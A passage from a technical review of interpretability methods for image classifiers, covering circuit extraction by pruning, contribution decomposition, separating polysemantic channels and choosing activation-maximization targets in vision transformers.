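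for any image. Without the absolute values, the scores would differ only in what they divide by. With them, they can disagree badly. Take a kernel that raises the target by 2 on one image, through its output on the left, and lowers it by 2 on another, through its output on the right. The mean activation doesn't depend on this kernel, so weight times gradient can give it a score of zero, even though removing it would change both responses. ActGrad gives it a positive score because the two effects occur at different positions. The opposite error is also possible: ActGrad can overrate a kernel whose effects at different positions cancel within every image.

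Hamblin and colleagues compared the scores on 60 AlexNet channels, 20 from each of the last three convolutional layers, at 13 subnetwork sizes from 99% of the kernels down to 0.1%. ActGrad preserved the channels' responses best overall. In a second AlexNet, further trained with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero, the three gradient-based scores did about equally well, though FORCE's correlation was about 0.08 higher at the smallest sizes. All three beat ranking kernels by the average size of their weights.

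Hamblin and colleagues then used ActGrad on all 896 channels in those three layers. In the penalized network, nearly every channel kept a correlation above 0.99 with half of its kernels. This was easier because the penalty had already reduced 18% of the kernels in the second layer, and between 37% and 46% in each later layer, to almost nothing. The penalized network was also slightly less accurate on ImageNet (53.0% against 56.6%). With a fifth of the kernels or fewer, the correlations varied widely between channels. A few channels kept a high correlation even with 0.1% of the kernels, but 81% of the circuits that small had no connected path from the image to the target, and they counted the correlation of those circuits as zero. The share of disconnected circuits was 30% with 0.5% of the kernels and 6% with 1%.

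Correlation can be high even when the circuit's responses are wrong. If the full network gives responses of 0, 2 and 4 on three images and the circuit gives 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1, although two of the responses are wrong. The published figures also use the absolute value of the correlation, so a circuit whose responses fell whenever the channel's rose would also score well. This is probably rare at large budgets. Still, reporting the signed correlation along with the mean error, which the pruning was supposed to minimize, would take no extra work.

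### Activation maximization on the pruned network

For channel 56, Hamblin and colleagues drew a circuit of 210 kernels, 1.6% of the original number. Each line represents a kernel and is red for excitation, blue for inhibition or grey for a mixture, with its width showing the kernel's score. The first layer's weights appear directly as small colour images. The diagram represents each later channel with an image optimized on the pruned network, whereas Olah and colleagues used images optimized on the full one. Using the pruned network is the right choice for a diagram, because each image then depends only on the connections shown.

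Optimizing the target on both networks provides a second test of the circuit. Both searches should use the same settings and the same starting noise, with several restarts. It also helps to run each network's image through the other network and record the target's activation, which doesn't rely on anyone's eye for similarity. The result means different things depending on the correlation:

| Correlation on photographs | Optimized images | Likely explanation |
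|---|---|---|
| High | Similar | The remaining kernels are enough for both the usual responses and the strongest pattern |
| High | Different | The removed kernels matter little on photographs but affect the search |
| Low | Similar | The circuit keeps the strongest pattern but loses weaker responses or other patterns |

The case in the second row can occur in practice. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) shows that a network can be altered so that its optimized images change drastically while its behavior on natural images stays essentially the same. In an AlexNet altered this way, Nanfack and colleagues found that a circuit with 30% of the weights still produced a channel's original optimized image, although the full network no longer did.

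Agreement between the images shows that the remaining kernels are sufficient for the pattern, but not that they are necessary. Another set of kernels might produce the same image, particularly if the network detects the pattern in several redundant ways. Agreement also doesn't make the channel's label more trustworthy. Both searches use the same regularizer, so a texture that the regularizer favours will appear in both images. If the full network's image is misleading, a faithful circuit will reproduce it.

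### Circuits for particular images

Scoring on random photographs is meant to find a circuit that preserves everything the target does. Scoring on a few selected images instead gives a smaller circuit for one kind of response, which can also be used to split a polysemantic channel.

Hamblin and colleagues tried this on channel 53 in AlexNet's fourth convolutional layer, whose top natural examples show concentric circles. They suspected that the channel recognizes circles of different sizes by combining separate detectors for large and small ones. To test the idea, they drew one large and one small circle, each fitted to the channel's receptive field, and extracted a circuit for each drawing. They measured the damage to a response as

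Σ_i |F_general(x_i) − F_circuit(x_i)| / Σ_i F_general(x_i)

where F_general is the response of a larger circuit for the whole channel. As they removed more kernels, each circuit held on to the response to its own circle after it had lost the response to the other. This is better evidence than a difference between the two lists of kernels would be, since almost any two images will rank kernels somewhat differently. But it rests on two drawings. Whether the channel handles photographs of wheels and coins in the same way is a separate question, which one could test by running such photographs through both circuits.

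A circuit extracted using one image can also preserve a channel's response to other images. In another experiment, a circuit extracted from a channel's inhibition by a single corner also preserved the inhibition by the same corner rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Hamblin and colleagues suggest that this is because the rotated corners contain the same lines in different positions. For example, an L has a vertical line at the left end of a horizontal one, and sliding the vertical line to the right end gives the L rotated by 90 degrees. If the circuit consists of a vertical and a horizontal line detector that both tolerate shifts, it will respond to all four rotations. The images that minimized the channel's activation in the circuit fit this explanation, because they contained many shifted copies of perpendicular lines. A corner rotated by 45 degrees has lines at other angles, so detecting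 it requires other kernels.

### Contribution decomposition

All the scores so far use the gradient at the actual input, which can miss a connection that has reached its limit. Suppose the target equals h until the earlier activation h reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When h = 2, the gradient is zero and so is ActGrad, but removing h would lower the target from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients avoids this by moving gradually from a baseline input, such as a blank image, to the real one and adding up the effect of each small change in h along the way:

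C_h = ∫ (∂F/∂h) · (dh/dα) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real image. If h rises steadily from 0 to 2, the target rises with it over the first half of the path, so the contribution is 1, as it should be.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* applies this method to ResNet-50, with ten steps along the path and each image's highest logit as the target. It sums each channel's contributions over positions, keeps the positive totals, and trains a sparse autoencoder on them instead of on activations. The autoencoder's sparse features, which the paper calls modes, are groups of channels that tend to raise the output together.

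To test the groups, the researchers took the mode most correlated with each ImageNet class and either removed its top channels or removed everything else. For the "black widow" class, removing 2% of a layer's channels, chosen from the two most correlated modes, greatly reduced accuracy on black widows but hardly affected other classes. Keeping only those channels left a network that could classify black widows and little else. Across all 1,000 classes, the researchers could stop the network from recognizing a class by removing fewer channels when the groups were based on contributions than when they were based on activations. Removal also became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network.

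These results are a good reason not to rank channels by activity alone. They don't show that Integrated Gradients is better than weight times gradient for extracting a circuit, because the main comparison was with activations. Integrated Gradients is also slower, taking 293 milliseconds per image compared with 93 for a simpler score that multiplies activations by normalized gradients.

The method would need some changes to produce a circuit for a hidden channel. Its target can be any single number computed from the network, so the channel's activation could replace the logit. But the published modes leave out negative contributions, which a circuit diagram needs to show inhibition. Summing over positions also loses information, because a channel that contributes +5 in one place and −5 in another gets a total of zero. In ResNet-50's early layers, channels with large positive contributions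 tend to have large negative ones too. The paper illustrates its modes with masked photographs that show which pixels contributed, so anyone who wants optimized images of the channels has to make them separately.

### Choices that change the diagram

Two people can extract quite different circuits for the same channel without either making a mistake. The main choices are:

| Choice | Effect on the diagram | What to report |
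|---|---|---|
| Budget | A small budget drops weak inputs and eventually breaks every path | Correlation and mean error at several budgets |
| Scoring rule | Changes the ranking of kernels and the number left in each layer | The exact formula, and any rescaling between layers |
| Image set | Favours the patterns that the images contain | The number and source of the images, and results on images not used for scoring |
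| Nodes shown | Hides part of the circuit | The number of channels drawn and the number in the circuit |

Rescaling matters because gradients can be systematically larger in some layers than in others. When Hamblin and colleagues kept a tenth of the kernels, the circuits contained almost all of the first layer. After they rescaled the scores to the same range in every layer, the circuits contained only 35% to 60% of it. Rescaling made some channels' responses more accurate and others less accurate, so it isn't obvious whether to rescale by default.

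Some surviving kernels have no path back to the image or no path forward to the target, and these should be removed before counting the circuit's kernels. A channel that has lost all its kernels can still affect the target through its bias, although a diagram of the remaining kernels would not show this. Hamblin and colleagues remove these biases from the circuits they draw. Removing them made a difference only at budgets below 10%, and the difference was usually small.

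Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) test how much a circuit depends on the image set in *Certified Circuits*. They delete each image with 60% probability, extract a circuit from the remaining images, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep a channel only if it is reliably in more than 95% of the circuits. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, adding, removing or replacing any one image would not change the decision to keep it. For the class "digital watch" in ResNet-101, the channels that failed the test mostly responded to hands and wrists.

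Each of their circuits is for a class, not a hidden channel. With about a third of the channels, the circuits classified 95% of their own class's images correctly, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits with 70% of the channels and 78% for the full network. Since they outperform the full network, they aren't reproducing it. The test also uses only images of the circuit's own class, so a circuit that always predicted that class would score 100%. For a hidden channel, it makes more sense to combine the resampling with the correlation between the channel's activations in the pruned and full networks.

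The number of channels shown in a circuit diagram is easy to overlook. Nanfack and colleagues draw only the four highest-scoring channels in each layer, even for circuits that keep 60% of the weights, so a correlation measured on the whole circuit is weak evidence about the part that a reader sees. One could also prune the network down to the drawn channels and report the correlation for that smaller network. If it is low, the diagram lists important inputs but doesn't explain how the network computes the target.

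Circuit sizes are also hard to compare between networks. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of pruned vision transformers, points out that circuits extracted from different models reproduce those models with different fidelity, so apparent differences in size are partly due to the extraction. It therefore compares sizes at matched fidelity. For two channels, this means comparing the smallest budgets at which their circuits reach the same correlation, say 0.95. The same caution applies to newer methods such as *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which automatically selects connections between the components of a vision transformer.

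## Separating the patterns in a channel that responds to several

A pruned circuit that faithfully reproduces a polysemantic channel still responds to all of the channel's patterns, so pruning alone doesn't make the optimized image easier to interpret. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers. The image that MACO produces for this channel contains pieces of each. A viewer with only this image might look for one object that combines them.

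### Why one image isn't enough

The image that most activates a channel can be a blend of patterns. Before its nonlinearity, a neuron adds up contributions from the layer below, so two patterns inside its receptive field can activate it more than either would alone. If clock parts give an activation of 6, cauliflower texture gives 5 and a crowded mixture gives 9, a perfect optimizer returns the mixture, even though no photograph looks like it. The best image can also contain only one of the patterns. If the two can't share a receptive field and the target is the channel mean, an image tiled with clocks scores 6, while an even split between clocks and cauliflower scores 5.5.

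Restarting from random points is an unreliable way to separate the patterns. If nine random starts in ten lead to the stronger pattern, three runs will all show that pattern 73% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. If the blend is the maximum, every run may produce the blend. Getting the same result from every restart therefore isn't evidence that a channel responds to only one thing.

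The photographs that most activate a channel rarely show blends, because few contain both patterns, but a short list of them may show only the stronger pattern. Longer lists give a rough idea of how many channels respond to more than one pattern. In *PURE*, Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) took the 100 images that most activated each of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer and split each set into two groups by visual similarity. For a few hundred neurons, the groups were much more uniform than the full set, which suggests that these neurons are the more polysemantic ones.

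The simplest remedy is to optimize several images at once and reward them for being different. For each image, *Feature Visualization* computes a matrix G, whose entry for channels i and j is

G_ij = Σ_p h_i(p) · h_j(p)

This matrix records which channels are active together but not where. The *diversity term* is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of every pair of images, and the search maximizes it along with the unit's activation. For unit 143 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4a, an ordinary optimized image suggested that the unit responds to the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that it responds to fur texture instead. Dataset examples supported this reading, including a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

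The term rewards any difference, including ones unrelated to the unit, and it sometimes adds irrelevant details such as eyes. It also doesn't sort the patterns. For a unit that responds to balls, the images showed several types of ball but didn't clearly separate footballs from golf or tennis balls. EnergyDPS doesn't sort its samples by pattern either.

### Starting from different photographs

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, used the dataset to decide which patterns to look for. Their procedure for a hidden unit in a version of AlexNet was:

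1. Collect the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activate the unit most. For a class neuron, use the roughly 1,300 training images of the class.
2. Record a vector of activations for each image. For a hidden unit, this comes from the unit's own layer.
3. Reduce the vectors to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors close together on a plane.
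4. Divide the points into k clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. Nguyen and colleagues used k = 10.
5. Average the 15 images nearest to each centre.
6. Run activation maximization once from each average image instead of from noise.

For the "bell pepper" class, this produced separate images of a single red pepper, several red ones, and green ones on the plant. The images for a given unit looked much alike in the first two layers but differed increasingly from the third layer on, first in pose and colour and, in later layers, in the kind of object.

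The starting image affects the result but doesn't fully determine it. When Nguyen and colleagues started from a mixture of two ostrich photographs, the search usually settled on one type of scene, such as large heads against a blue sky or distant birds on a plain. It redrew the birds and often changed their number. The ostriches evidently came from the network, but the colours and layout may have come from the photographs. A difference between two of these images therefore isn't enough to show that the unit distinguishes between them.

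The method failed on hidden units in the sixth and seventh layers, which are fully connected and have no spatial grid. One unit in the sixth layer had turtles, scuba divers, sharks, human faces and trucks among its top images. Yet the search produced something like a turtle with goggles even when it started from an average of faces or vehicles. The blend may have been the strongest input the search could reach, in which case a better starting image couldn't have helped. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unit detected underwater scenes, a goggle-like outline or a real mixture. They also set k by hand and left open how to find the true number of patterns.

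### Clustering by contribution

Dreyer and colleagues start from the idea that two unrelated patterns should reach a neuron through different inputs. For neuron k and each of its top 100 images, *PURE* computes the contribution of every neuron i in the layer below:

R_i = A_i · ∂A_k/∂A_i

where A_i and A_k are the two neurons' activations on that image. This is activation times gradient, as in the ActGrad pruning score, but it keeps its sign and stays separate for each image. K-means then clusters the 100 vectors of contributions, and each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". To find out which pattern is present in a new image, one computes its contributions and picks the nearest cluster centre.

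Clustering by contribution ignores things in the image that don't affect the neuron. Take a neuron that responds to dogs and mazes, with a weight of 1 from a snout detector, 1 from a hedge-corner detector and 0 from a sky detector:

| Image | Activations (snout, corner, sky) | Contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Dog outdoors | (3, 0, 5) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Dog indoors | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0, 0) |
| Maze outdoors | (0, 3, 5) | (0, 3, 0) |

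When the images are compared by their activations, the sky makes the outdoor dog closer to the maze (a distance of 4.2) than to the other dog (5). The two dogs are identical when compared by contributions. A real example is neuron 1028 in ResNet-101, which responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images contained aeroplanes or boats, so comparing activations made the images look more different than they should.

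Dreyer and colleagues tested the clusters on three ResNets. They cropped each top image to the part relevant to the neuron, passed the crops through CLIP and measured the distances between the resulting vectors. Distances should be small within a cluster and large between clusters. *PURE* did better on both measures than clustering by activations, and nearly as well as clustering the crops with DINOv2, a separate image model. Its advantage over activations held for two to five clusters. *PURE* separated printed letters from orcas in one neuron, and badgers from hot dogs with ketchup and mustard in another.

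The distances are useful for comparing methods but not for deciding whether a neuron is polysemantic. K-means always returns the number of clusters requested, even when the data have none. If points are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and split at the midpoint, the average distance is 1/6 between points in the same half and 1/2 between points in different halves, which looks like a clear separation. The effect is weaker for CLIP vectors, which have many dimensions, but a split should still be compared with one made on data that have no clusters.

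Two clusters were also too few for some neurons. Neuron 1177 in ResNet-50 seemed to have three patterns, and splitting it in two hardly improved the distances. For other neurons, many near-identical images of one class, such as lacewings, formed a tight cluster and distorted the rest.

Another limitation of *PURE* is that its virtual neurons have no activation to maximize, because they are labels for groups of images, not parts of the network. Dreyer and colleagues illustrate them with cropped photographs. One could start a search from each cluster, as in multifaceted visualization, but the search would still maximize the original neuron's activation and could drift back to a blend of patterns.

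### Giving each pattern its own channel

Hesse and colleagues solve this problem by rewriting the network. They first look for channels that are relevant to more than one class. A channel is relevant to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the total contribution to the class logit on at least 75% of the class's training images. For each such class, they average the contributions that the channel receives from the layer below into one vector. If the cosine similarity between two of these vectors is below 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic for that pair of classes. Channel 1660's vectors for clocks and cauliflowers have a cosine similarity of 0.47.

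They then divide the channel's incoming weights W into three parts. W₁ comes from inputs that matter mainly for the first class, W₂ from inputs that matter mainly for the second, and W₀ is the rest. Three new channels replace the old one:

| New channel | Incoming weights | Weight into the original channel |
|---|---|---|
| First pattern | W₁ + W₀ | +1 |
| Second pattern | W₂ + W₀ | +1 |
| Residual | W₀ | −1 |

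The residual channel corrects for counting W₀ twice:

(W₁ + W₀) + (W₂ + W₀) − W₀ = W

The network's output therefore stays the same, provided that the nonlinearity comes after the three channels have been added. If each channel had its own nonlinearity, the output could change. For example, if W₀ contributed −1 and W₁ and W₂ contributed 1 each, the original channel would give 1, but all three new channels would give 0.

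Activation maximization can be applied to each new channel as to any other. In the MACO images for channel 1660, the clock and the cauliflower are more isolated than before, although the clock image still shows faint cauliflower texture. Hesse and colleagues suggest that this remaining texture comes from the weights in W₀, which both channels share.

They also measured the new channels' activations on validation photographs, for every polysemantic channel they had found in the layer. The figures are percentages of the original channel's activation:

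| Photographs | First-pattern channel | Second-pattern channel | Residual channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114 | −9 | 0 |
| Second class | −21 | 125 | 0 |

This is a good separation. A new channel can exceed 100% because it lacks weights that inhibited the original channel on those photographs. In each row, the sum of the first two columns minus the third should be 100, but the results are 105 and 104. The paper doesn't explain this small discrepancy.

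Losing inhibitory weights also affects the optimized image. If inputs associated with cauliflowers normally suppress the response to clocks, the clock channel lacks that suppression, so its image may contain things that would have reduced the original channel's activation. Running the image through the original channel would show whether it does.

The method depends on class labels, so it can miss two patterns that occur within one class or that don't belong to any class. That makes it less suitable for earlier layers, and Hesse and colleagues tested only the last convolutional layer. They chose the thresholds by hand and separated one pair of patterns at a time, though they expect repeating the procedure would separate more. The evidence that the optimized images improve comes from a single channel.

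### Sparse features as targets

The methods above divide a single channel. A sparse autoencoder instead represents the whole layer's activations with sparse features, which replace channels as the targets of activation maximization. This requires no class labels and no guess about how many patterns each channel has, but it requires choosing a layer, the number of features (the *dictionary size*) and the strength of the sparsity penalty.

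*SALVE* trains its autoencoder on the last layer before the classifier, in a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to recognize ten classes. Its encoder is linear, so each sparse feature is a direction plus a constant, and the gradient doesn't vanish as it does with a hard gate. But the features can also be negative. If a feature is strongly negative on the images of a class, maximizing it shows the opposite of what the network uses it for, so the experimenter should minimize it instead.

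*SALVE*'s example is a feature associated with golf balls. During the search, round shapes appeared first and the dimpled texture followed. The result is readable, but the case is fairly easy because there were only ten classes, and one feature tended to dominate for each class at that layer. It doesn't show that the method can separate a channel like 1660. *SALVE* also changed the classifier's weights to suppress single features. Suppressing the "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and barely affected the other classes. This is good evidence that the network relies on the feature, but not that an optimized image depicts it correctly.

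*SALVE* trained ten autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds and data order, and each learned a different set of features. Suppressing the dominant feature for a class had nearly the same effect every time, so the differences mattered little for controlling the classifier. They matter more for visualization, because a feature visualized in one run may have no exact counterpart in another. With CIFAR-100's 100 classes, more features were shared between classes, including one that responded to babies, boys and girls.

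A weak sparsity penalty leaves patterns mixed together, and a strong one can prevent some features from ever becoming active. Park and colleagues measured part of this trade-off in their network for microscope images of neurons, whose layer has 512 channels:

| Dictionary size | Sparsity penalty | Features active at once | Features in use | Variance not reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 800 | 2.7 | 1,021 | 73% |
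| 4,096 | 800 | 7.6 | 3,970 | 40% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 3,733 | 30% |
| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 3,850 | 24% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 3,866 | 72% |

Doubling the dictionary from 4,096 to 8,192 improved the reconstruction but slightly reduced the number of features in use. Park and colleagues chose the strongest penalty, 3,200, for the features they visualized. With that setting, the autoencoder failed to reconstruct 72% of the layer's variance in the sweep. A simple classifier trained on the features still identified the type of neuron 88% of the time, compared with 90% for the original channels, which means that much of the missing variance wasn't needed for that task. But an optimized image of a sparse feature can't show what the autoencoder left out, which may include some of a channel's patterns.

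Ordinary channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, while the sparse features responded to more specific structures, such as the nuclear envelope. Park and colleagues compared the optimized images with microscope images by eye, but didn't measure whether the optimized images helped anyone predict a feature's response.

### One concept or several

All these methods can unnecessarily split a unit that responds to different views of one concept, such as the red and green peppers in Nguyen and colleagues' images. Splitting is warranted for channel 55 of mixed4e because cat faces and car fronts, which both activate it, are different concepts.

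Neuron 271 of ResNet-50 responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, and Dreyer and colleagues think that it detects triangular shapes. If they are right, it should also respond to a tent or a slice of pizza. Someone who saw separate pictures of a windmill and a dog would have no reason to expect this. CLIP puts the windmills and dogs in different clusters, so an evaluation based on CLIP would reward a method for wrongly separating them.

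Class labels alone can't show whether a channel responds to separate patterns, because unrelated classes can share a visual element. One of *SALVE*'s features, for example, responds to churches and to old, column-shaped petrol pumps, which share a tower-like form. Hesse and colleagues' cosine test is better, because patterns that share an element should also share inputs. To choose the threshold, they compared the cosines with the classes' similarity in WordNet, a database that organizes words by meaning. Almost all pairs with a cosine below 0.5 had very different meanings.

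Even so, different inputs don't always mean different concepts. At the layer where InceptionV1's dog-head circuit combines left-facing and right-facing heads, *PURE* would probably split the unit because the two views have largely different inputs. But the unit represents one concept, since later layers process both views the same way. To check this for another unit, one could compare how each pattern affects the next layer when the patterns activate the unit equally.

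A blended image is also ambiguous in another way. Park and colleagues count the presence of mitochondria and lysosomes in the same place as a single concept, but they call a channel polysemantic if it responds to either one. Both units could produce an optimized image full of mitochondria and lysosomes. Testing the parts separately would tell them apart:

| What the unit detects | Response to A alone | Response to B alone | Response to A and B together |
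|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two unrelated patterns | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| The two patterns in combination | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| An element that both patterns contain | Strong | Strong | Strong |

The first and third rows are the same, so these tests can't distinguish a polysemantic unit from a triangle detector. Telling them apart requires an image containing only the suspected common element, such as a plain triangle with no fur or windmill.

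## Choosing which parts of a vision transformer to visualize

In a convolutional network, a channel is the obvious unit to visualize first, even if it later needs splitting. A transformer block computes several sets of activations for every patch. Activation maximization produces readable images for some sets and noise for others, so the experimenter has to choose the target more carefully.

### Candidate targets in a block

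The table gives the main candidates in ViT-B/16, the version of ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches:

| Target | Numbers per patch | What the model does with them | Could one rotate the coordinates without changing the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 768 each (12 heads of 64) | Compares patches within each head | Yes, within each head |
| Values | 768 (12 heads of 64) | Averages them over patches, using the attention weights | Yes, within each head |
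| Attention output | 768 | Adds it to the residual stream | Yes, along with the whole stream |
| Feed-forward hidden units | 3,072 | Projects them back to 768 numbers and adds these to the stream | No |
| Residual stream | 768 | Passes it to every later block | Yes, along with every matrix that reads or writes it |

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes the same difficulty for Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. Grad-CAM uses a layer's activation maps in a convolutional network, but in a transformer, several places in a block could supply the maps.

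Whichever target the experimenter picks, one coordinate has a value at every patch, and the search needs a single number. The usual solution is to add the values up:

a(x) = Σ_p A_p,i(x)

where A_p,i is coordinate i of the chosen vector at patch p. This is the counterpart of summing a convolutional channel over its positions, and it rewards repeated copies of a pattern in the same way. Most of these coordinates can also be strongly negative, so it is worth running a second search on −a(x). The feed-forward hidden units are an exception. Their nonlinearity, GELU, never gives a value below about −0.17.

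The sum can include or omit the class token, the extra token that feeds the classifier. It is only one of 197 terms in ViT-B/16, but its activations can follow a different distribution from those of the patches. For this reason, *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) offers separate sparse autoencoders for the class token and the patches. Prisma is an open-source toolkit for recording and changing the internal activations of more than 75 image and video transformers. It includes over 80 trained sparse autoencoders and tools for tracing circuits, viewing attention and finding top natural examples. Activation maximization isn't on the published list of tools, but the toolkit's access to internal activations provides most of what a search needs.

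### Comparing the targets in 38 models

Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, made the first broad comparison of these targets. Their procedure was:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Make eight copies of the image and shift each by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically.
3. Multiply each copy's pixel values by a random factor between 0.37 and 2.7, and add a random constant between −1 and 1 to each colour.
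4. Add random noise to every pixel, with a standard deviation that falls from 0.5 at the first step to zero at the last.
5. Sum the chosen coordinate over all patches and all eight copies, and penalize total variation with a weight of 0.00005.
6. Update the image with Adam and repeat for 400 steps, with a step size that falls from 0.1 to zero.

The paper calls step 4 Gaussian smoothing, but the step adds noise and doesn't blur anything. The published formula also adds the total variation to a quantity the search maximizes. As written, the formula would reward noise, so anyone reimplementing the method should subtract the total variation instead.

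In ViT-B/16, the images for queries, keys and values consisted mostly of high-frequency patterns and looked no different in early blocks than in late ones. The feed-forward hidden units, taken after the GELU, gave readable images in all 12 blocks, which progressed from edges and textures to parts and whole objects, much as in convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues then visualized 38 models, including DeiT, Swin and other vision transformer variants. They judged readability by eye, so they showed a large difference between the feed-forward units and the other targets but didn't measure its size.

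They also showed each optimized image next to one of the natural images that activated its unit most and a map of the unit's activation at each patch. One optimized image from block 5 looked like gravel. The photograph beside it showed a lizard on a gravel road, and the map was bright on the gravel and dark on the lizard. Without the map, the photograph might have suggested that the unit detects lizards.

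The optimized images for transformers had clearer backgrounds than those for convolutional networks. Ghiasi and colleagues suspected from this that transformers use backgrounds more, and tested the idea by masking either the objects or the backgrounds in ImageNet photographs. With only the background visible, ViT-B/16 kept 31.6% of its top-5 accuracy and the convolutional ResNet-50 kept 18.7%. Transformers also did better with only the object visible, at 95.6% against 89.7%. The masks were rectangles, so some background remained around the objects, but the experiment is much better evidence about the models than the appearance of the optimized images.

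### Why queries, keys and values gave noise

Ghiasi and colleagues attribute the noise to crowding. A layer with only 768 coordinates has to store many concepts in each one, whereas 3,072 hidden units leave room to separate them. This fits both the main comparison and their observation that the problem gets worse in deeper blocks, which presumably represent more concepts. Image patches do seem to represent many concepts at once. In a version of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues found more than 500 sparse features active per patch, compared with 12 to 74 per token in the language model GPT-2 Small. They caution that this may partly reflect training methods designed for language.

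But the feed-forward hidden units differ from queries and keys in more than number. Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*, point out that the coordinates of queries and keys are arbitrary. Let W_q and W_k be the matrices that produce one head's queries and keys. For any invertible matrix M, one can replace W_q with MᵀW_q and W_k with M⁻¹W_k, and every attention score stays the same:

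(MᵀW_q x)ᵀ(M⁻¹W_k y) = (W_q x)ᵀ(W_k y)

Suppose a query is (2, 0) and a key is (3, 0). Their score is 6, all from the first coordinate. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 1.41) and (2.12, 2.12). The score is still 6, but each coordinate contributes half. Because the scores are equal, training should not favor the first version. The same argument applies to values, because the matrix that follows them can undo any change of coordinates. It doesn't apply to the feed-forward hidden units, because the GELU acts on each one separately.

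If this explanation is right, single coordinates of queries and keys would give poor images even if there were 3,072 of them. Three findings suggest that it accounts for at least part of the noise.

In an appendix, Ghiasi and colleagues visualized the inputs of the attention layers. In early blocks, these inputs gave roughly readable images, but the queries, keys and values did not. The queries, keys and values are linear functions of the input and, like it, have 768 coordinates. A linear map can't add concepts that its input lacks, so the images didn't become worse because more concepts were crowded into the same number of coordinates. They could have become worse because the new coordinates are less meaningful.

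Crowding should also produce recognizable mixtures more often than it produces noise. Polysemantic channels in convolutional networks usually give images that contain pieces of each pattern, such as the clock and cauliflower for ResNet-50's channel 1660. This is weaker evidence, because the image for a coordinate that mixes hundreds of concepts might still look like noise.

More capacity doesn't reliably make units easier to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) tested the idea that larger models can dedicate more units to single features, and found no practically relevant improvement in interpretability. It compared whole models, so it doesn't rule out an effect of width within a block.

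Noisy gradients are another possible cause. Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that gradients become less informative in large transformers, and Görgün and colleagues found that most methods struggle to produce interpretable images for these models. Noisy gradients may well limit the results for every target, which is a reason to add the stronger image priors of methods such as VITAL and EnergyDPS. But they can't be the main reason for the difference between a block's queries and its feed-forward units, because the gradients for both pass through the same earlier blocks.

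Maximizing random directions in the space of the 3,072 hidden units would be a fairly simple way to test whether crowding or arbitrary coordinates is the better explanation. These directions lie in a space with just as many dimensions as the single units have, but the GELU is not applied along them. If the resulting images were noise, the choice of coordinates would be the main problem. If they were about as readable as the images for single units, crowding would be the better explanation.

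### Coordinates of the residual stream

Zhu and Cangelosi visualized single coordinates of the residual stream, a target that Ghiasi and colleagues had largely abandoned. They used ViT-B/16 and ran the search for 1,000 steps. Their images for intermediate layers cover layers 1 to 5. Layers 1 and 2 show fine dots, lines and stripes, layers 3 and 4 show larger groupings, and layer 5 shows complex patterns that extend over the whole image. Zhu and Cangelosi interpret these as a progression from texture towards objects.

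Although the two studies chose different targets, both found that patterns progress from simple to complex with depth. Ghiasi and colleagues' appendix also visualizes attention-layer inputs, which are nearly the same quantity as the residual stream. Those visualizations were roughly readable in early blocks but failed in deep ones. Zhu and Cangelosi similarly acknowledge that their images become harder to interpret in deeper layers and larger models. Their results therefore add to the evidence that early residual coordinates can give structured images, but they don't show that the residual stream works as a target throughout the network.

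The dots and stripes in layers 1 and 2 may not be features. When Zhu and Cangelosi used a similar search to fool the classifier with small changes to photographs, the changes for ViT-B/16 formed a grid or checkerboard, and those for ResNet50V2 mostly didn't. They attribute the grid to the way the transformer cuts the image into patches. The same grid could appear in an optimized image whatever the coordinate detects. Comparing images for several coordinates of the same layer, or for a network with random weights, would help identify such a grid. The paper has no quantitative test of the intermediate images.

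Zhu and Cangelosi also suggest that larger models learn more abstract features, since ViT-B/16 has 86 million parameters and MobileNet has 4.2 million. But the comparison includes only one transformer, so the effect of its size can't be separated from that of its architecture. The images could also look abstract because the target was a residual coordinate.

### The last block

Ghiasi and colleagues found that the last block of ViT-B/16 treats location differently from the other blocks. In one experiment, they kept the class token out of blocks 1 to 11, so the patches could attend only to one another. At block 12, they inserted a fixed class-token vector, computed without any image, and let it attend to the patches. In a second experiment, they left the network intact but applied the classifier, with no retraining, to a patch's final vector instead of the class token's.

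| Condition | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20% |
| Class token isolated until the last block | 78.61% |
| Classifier applied to one patch, averaged over patches | 75.75% |
| Classifier applied to the best patch position | 80.16% |

The class token can evidently collect most of the information needed for classification in a single block. The patches also contain enough information about the whole image to classify it, even though the classifier was never applied to them during training. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that the last block works like average pooling, which replaces the values at all positions with their average.

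They supported this with a masking test. They took a unit's top images, blacked out the patches where the unit was inactive, and then removed more and more of the active ones. If each patch's activation depends on its own content, removing half of the active patches should remove about half of the activity. It did in every block except the last.

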